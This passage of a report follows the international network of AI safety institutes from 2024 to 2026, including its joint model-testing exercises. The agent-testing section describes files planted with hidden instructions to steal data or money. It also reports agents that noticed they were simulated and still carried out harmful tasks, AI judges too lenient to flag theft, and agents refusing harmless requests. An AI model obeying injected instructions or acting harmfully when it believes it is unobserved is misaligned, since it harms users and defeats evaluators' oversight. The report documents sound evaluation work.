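Adan and colleagues suggested joint funding to pay for the secretariat, support more ambitious projects and help members that could not afford to take part. Contributions could be voluntary at first and later follow a formula based on factors such as GDP. They were also open to money from companies and philanthropic organisations, especially for particular projects, if the network had stronger transparency rules. However, company money would weaken the safeguards against capture. A company barred from the group that sets priorities could still influence them by choosing which projects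 to fund, and transparency rules would reveal that influence but not remove it.

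## What the network did, November 2024 to December 2026

The network's members left most of these questions open when they met in San Francisco. They did agree on a mission statement with four areas of work: research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, common practice in testing, shared ways of interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at every level of development. Members would share research and the results of their own tests only "as appropriate", so none of them was obliged to disclose anything.

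The US institute became the network's first chair, according to NIST's fact sheet on the meeting, *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch*. Members also agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. Few would dispute these principles, but applying them was harder, and the hosts planned to ask the experts at the meeting for advice on how to do it.

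Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio and video made with AI. Members had drawn up a joint research agenda that covered ways to label such content and to stop models from producing harmful material. The funders did not pool this money. For the first year, the American aid agency USAID set aside $3.8 million, South Korea $1.8 million and Australia about $1.4 million. The Knight Foundation promised $3 million, the AI Safety Fund, a joint venture of AI companies and philanthropies, $1 million, and the Omidyar Network $250,000. South Korea intended to pay for four years, for a total of $7.2 million. USAID's pledge was the largest for the first year but also the least specific, covering several kinds of AI work in the agency's partner countries. The Trump administration closed the agency in 2025.

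National security testing remained with individual countries. As the meeting opened, the US announced a taskforce to test AI models for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The US institute would lead the taskforce, whose members were all American departments and agencies.

### Three institutes test one model

By then the American, British and Singaporean institutes had completed the network's first joint testing exercise, in which they tested the same AI model to compare and improve their methods. They chose Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download, so they needed no special access and put no secrets at risk. The institutes acknowledge in *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2024) that at least two of their three public benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal much about a modern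 model. This mattered little because they wanted to find out whether three teams running the same test would get the same answer.

One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples before each question and asked it to reason step by step, and two of them used the same eight examples. Their first scores still differed by more than 5 percentage points.

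The teams then exchanged code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to two settings, which controlled how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how long the model's reasoning could run. A model can solve a problem and still score zero if the software misses the answer or cuts the text off too early. After the corrections, Singapore's score for the same model rose from 89.9% to 96.2%.

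| Institute | School mathematics (GSM8K), corrected | Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0) | Prompt for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% | 77.5 | Basic instructions, four examples |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3 | Basic instructions, no examples |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7 | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning, no examples |

Debugging could not remove the teams' disagreement on SQuAD2.0, a reading test. Some of its questions are not answered in the accompanying text, which shows whether a model will invent an answer. The American team spent extra time refining its prompts and got a score over 9 points higher than the British team's. Neither score is a mistake, but the American one is a better guide to the most the model can do, while the British one is probably closer to what a casual user would get. The teams suggested reporting the spread of scores across different prompts.

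Only the US ran the remaining benchmark, which covers fourteen languages. The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, but the worked examples were all in English, which may explain part of the gap.

### The second exercise and two new names

Members addressed the language problem in a second exercise, published in February 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore gave two freely available models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. (The paper's first author, Sumaya Nur Adan, also co-wrote the IAPS commentary.) An AI model scored the answers and people checked the scores. The model and the human reviewers disagreed more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, and almost 19% of the time in Japanese. Japan helped lead the language tests, and the UK led a separate set of tests on cybersecurity.

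The US, the network's chair, probably did not take part in any meaningful way. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) lists nine of the ten members as leaders or participants and leaves out the US. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues record some American input on the cybersecurity analysis, but they rate the evidence for it as low and found no American among the credited authors.

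Later that month the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers wanted it to concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's work changed less than the new name suggests, since its published tests from 2024 were already mostly about chemistry, biology and hacking.

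The American change went further. In June 2025 the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instructed it to write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry develop voluntary standards. CAISI remained in the network.

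### Testing agents in nine languages

The heads of the institutes met again in Vancouver in July 2025, alongside a large machine-learning conference. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists representatives of nine members at the meeting, including the US but not Kenya. Kenya did contribute to the third testing exercise, published at the same time, but the US did not.

This exercise tested agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that it had two parts, with Singapore leading tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the UK leading tests on cybersecurity. Only three members ran the cybersecurity tests, the UK, Australia and the European Commission's AI Office, according to the Commission's *AI Office contributes to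 the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

For the part on fraud and leaks, the institutes prepared 156 tasks in English and translated them into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user made a harmless request, but a file the agent had to open contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. Others were harmless but easy to mishandle, such as a request to publish a batch of posts, one of which contained a password. All the tools were simulated, so no real money or data could be stolen or leaked.

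Two models acted as agents, a larger one that only its developer can run and a smaller one that anyone can download. Two other models judged what the agents did, and people then made their own judgments. On average across the nine languages, the larger agent passed about 46% of tasks and the smaller one about 23%. In the second exercise, where models only had to hold a conversation, the best results had been around 99%.

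These figures combine several kinds of failure. An agent failed if it carried out a crime or refused a harmless request, and on the easily mishandled tasks it could also fail because it did not know how to use a tool. Such tool-use failures affected about 30% of the harmless tasks in English. The low pass rates therefore reflect a lack of skill as well as dangerous behaviour, and as agents become more skilful they could complete more tasks, whether harmless or harmful. Seah and colleagues warn that the samples were small, that they ran each combination of model and language only once, and that the two exercises used different models and topics.

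Overall, the agents were slightly safer in English, but only because the larger agent did better in it. The smaller agent was no safer in English than in other languages, and no language was consistently the safest or most dangerous.

The results for the judges are probably more useful, because testers now commonly use AI models to grade other AI models. One judge disagreed with the human assessors on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Both were usually too lenient. In one task an agent had to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

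Other lessons came from problems during testing. A simulated search tool did not accept the real website's commands, so agents that used them failed. Some agents noticed that they were in a simulation and went ahead with a harmful task while warning against doing it in real life. Translation also caused trouble, because a name changed in a task had to be changed in the code of every tool that used it. France found a flaw in the judges' instructions, which asked them to identify the type of task even though the testers already knew it.

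### Who designed the tests and who ran them

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues went through the published reports on all three exercises and noted what each institute had contributed to the design and whether it had run any models itself. This gave them 29 records, covering ten institutes in each of the first two exercises and nine in the third, which the US missed. By October 2026 they had found no fourth exercise.

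| Recorded part in the three exercises | Institutes | Exercises they helped design |
|---|---|---|
| Led and ran models every time | Singapore, UK | All three |
| Led and ran models once, with a smaller part in another exercise | Japan, US | One each |
| Never led, but ran models twice | Australia | Two |
| Never led, but ran models once | EU AI Office, France, South Korea | France two, South Korea one, EU AI Office none |
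| Ran no models | Canada, Kenya | Kenya one, Canada none |

Singapore and the UK led most of the exercises, and whoever led an exercise also ran its models. Kenya's staff assessed answers in Kiswahili for the second exercise and took on a larger role in the third, writing ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues call this arrangement "extractive collaboration", in which one side supplies content and the other keeps control of the test.

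That label seems too strong for what the records can support. Canada, a rich country, had much the same role as Kenya, and either of them may have chosen it. The report on the pilot names only its three leaders, so seven of the 29 records are blank. Running the models centrally also has a technical advantage, since scores easily drifted apart in the pilot when each institute used its own set-up. The study is more convincing on the consequences. An institute that has never run the models cannot easily repeat a test when a new version appears, and the automatic judges were least reliable in languages such as Kiswahili, whose speakers had the least say over the scoring.

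### San Diego and the new name

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, with CAISI as host. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at that meeting, and the UK took on the new role of Network Coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development. It also presents trust in AI as a condition for wider use and economic growth. The new name also fit changes among the members, since neither the British nor the American body still had "safety" in its name.

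The British and US governments described the network's purpose differently. British officials wrote about public trust and helping partners to test AI well. NIST said in February 2026 that CAISI took part to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". NIST also credited CAISI with founding the network, although CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute when the network was founded.

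They could still agree on method. The members' conclusions from San Diego appear in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026. There are eight points of consensus:

- Evaluators should decide what an evaluation is for before they begin.
- They should explain their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work.
- They should choose settings that match the purpose, which may be to find a model's best performance or its everyday performance.
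- They should check the quality of results, for instance by reading transcripts.
- They should describe each evaluation separately.
- They should make the main findings clear to non-specialists.
- They should report uncertainty and make test conditions realistic.
- They should take different languages and cultures into account.

Several of these points come directly from the joint exercises. The three institutes found the fault behind Singapore's mathematics score by reading transcripts, and the advice about settings deals with their dispute over the reading test. None of the points covers what a government or company should do when a model turns out to be dangerous.

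Members and companies could not settle five further questions. They disagreed about whether every evaluation needs a "risk model", an account of how the ability being tested could lead to real harm. They also left open what to test first when money and staff are short, how much to publish about methods that might help others reproduce a dangerous ability, how flexible a standard report template should be, and how to test a complete AI system as opposed to the model inside it.

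### The first best-practice guide

The network's first guide followed in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), credited to the network under its new initials, is for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic grading. It covers the steps in order, from choosing a purpose and a benchmark to writing code and finding errors.

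The most useful passage in NAAIMES is on comparing models. Evaluators should always score different models' answers by the same rules, but need not always use the same prompts. They should keep the prompt fixed to learn whether it suits one model better than another, and look for the best prompt for each model to learn the most that each can do. The three institutes had lacked this distinction when their reading scores diverged in 2024. NAAIMES also recommends checking automatic grades against human judgement on a representative sample, and warns that automatic grading can tempt evaluators to measure whatever is easy to score by machine.

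The guide does not cover building new tests, interpreting results, testing agents, trying to break a model's safeguards, or studying whether a model really helps people do something harmful. The last two are among the most direct ways to study serious misuse, and the network had run its own exercise on testing agents a year earlier. NAAIMES reasons that new evaluators will probably start with automated tests, and says it may cover the other kinds later.

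Much of the guide builds on American work. It refers repeatedly to NIST AI 800-2, a document on automated benchmark tests that CAISI drafted. The US therefore influenced the network's written advice more than its absence from the third exercise would suggest.

Three members also published their own papers on the questions left open in February, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore wrote about testing whole systems. Canada argued for as much openness as possible, except about details such as data on weapons or cyberattacks and ways to defeat safeguards. France advised evaluators with few resources to ask first which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, and to begin with quick, cheap tests. The network planned to work next on best practice for agents.

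### Members, companies and China in 2026

The network still had the same ten members in July 2026. Official accounts describe them all as members and mention no tiers, secretariat or common fund. The UK leads the joint work as coordinator. UK AISI described this as its role "in 2026", which may mean the post lasts a year, but the UK government has not explained how the members fill it.

Companies attended the meetings in San Francisco, San Diego and Seoul and helped frame the open questions, but the official accounts give them no formal status. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026).

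China is still not a member. Scientists from governments outside the network attended the San Francisco meeting, but the American fact sheet does not name their countries, and the official accounts of later meetings mention no Chinese participants. The US and China held their 2026 talks on AI bilaterally. In September, the US announced a US-China dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios (September 2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

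In September 2026 President Trump began a campaign to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). By November, the American centre had changed its name again, from CAISI to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, shows that the US centre was also in some disarray. It had hired and fired a director within days in April, his successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. The centre's budget was still $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and in August members of Congress began asking why it no longer published its reports on AI models. Two former officials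 said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could now soften or suppress the centre's findings, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more attention and money.
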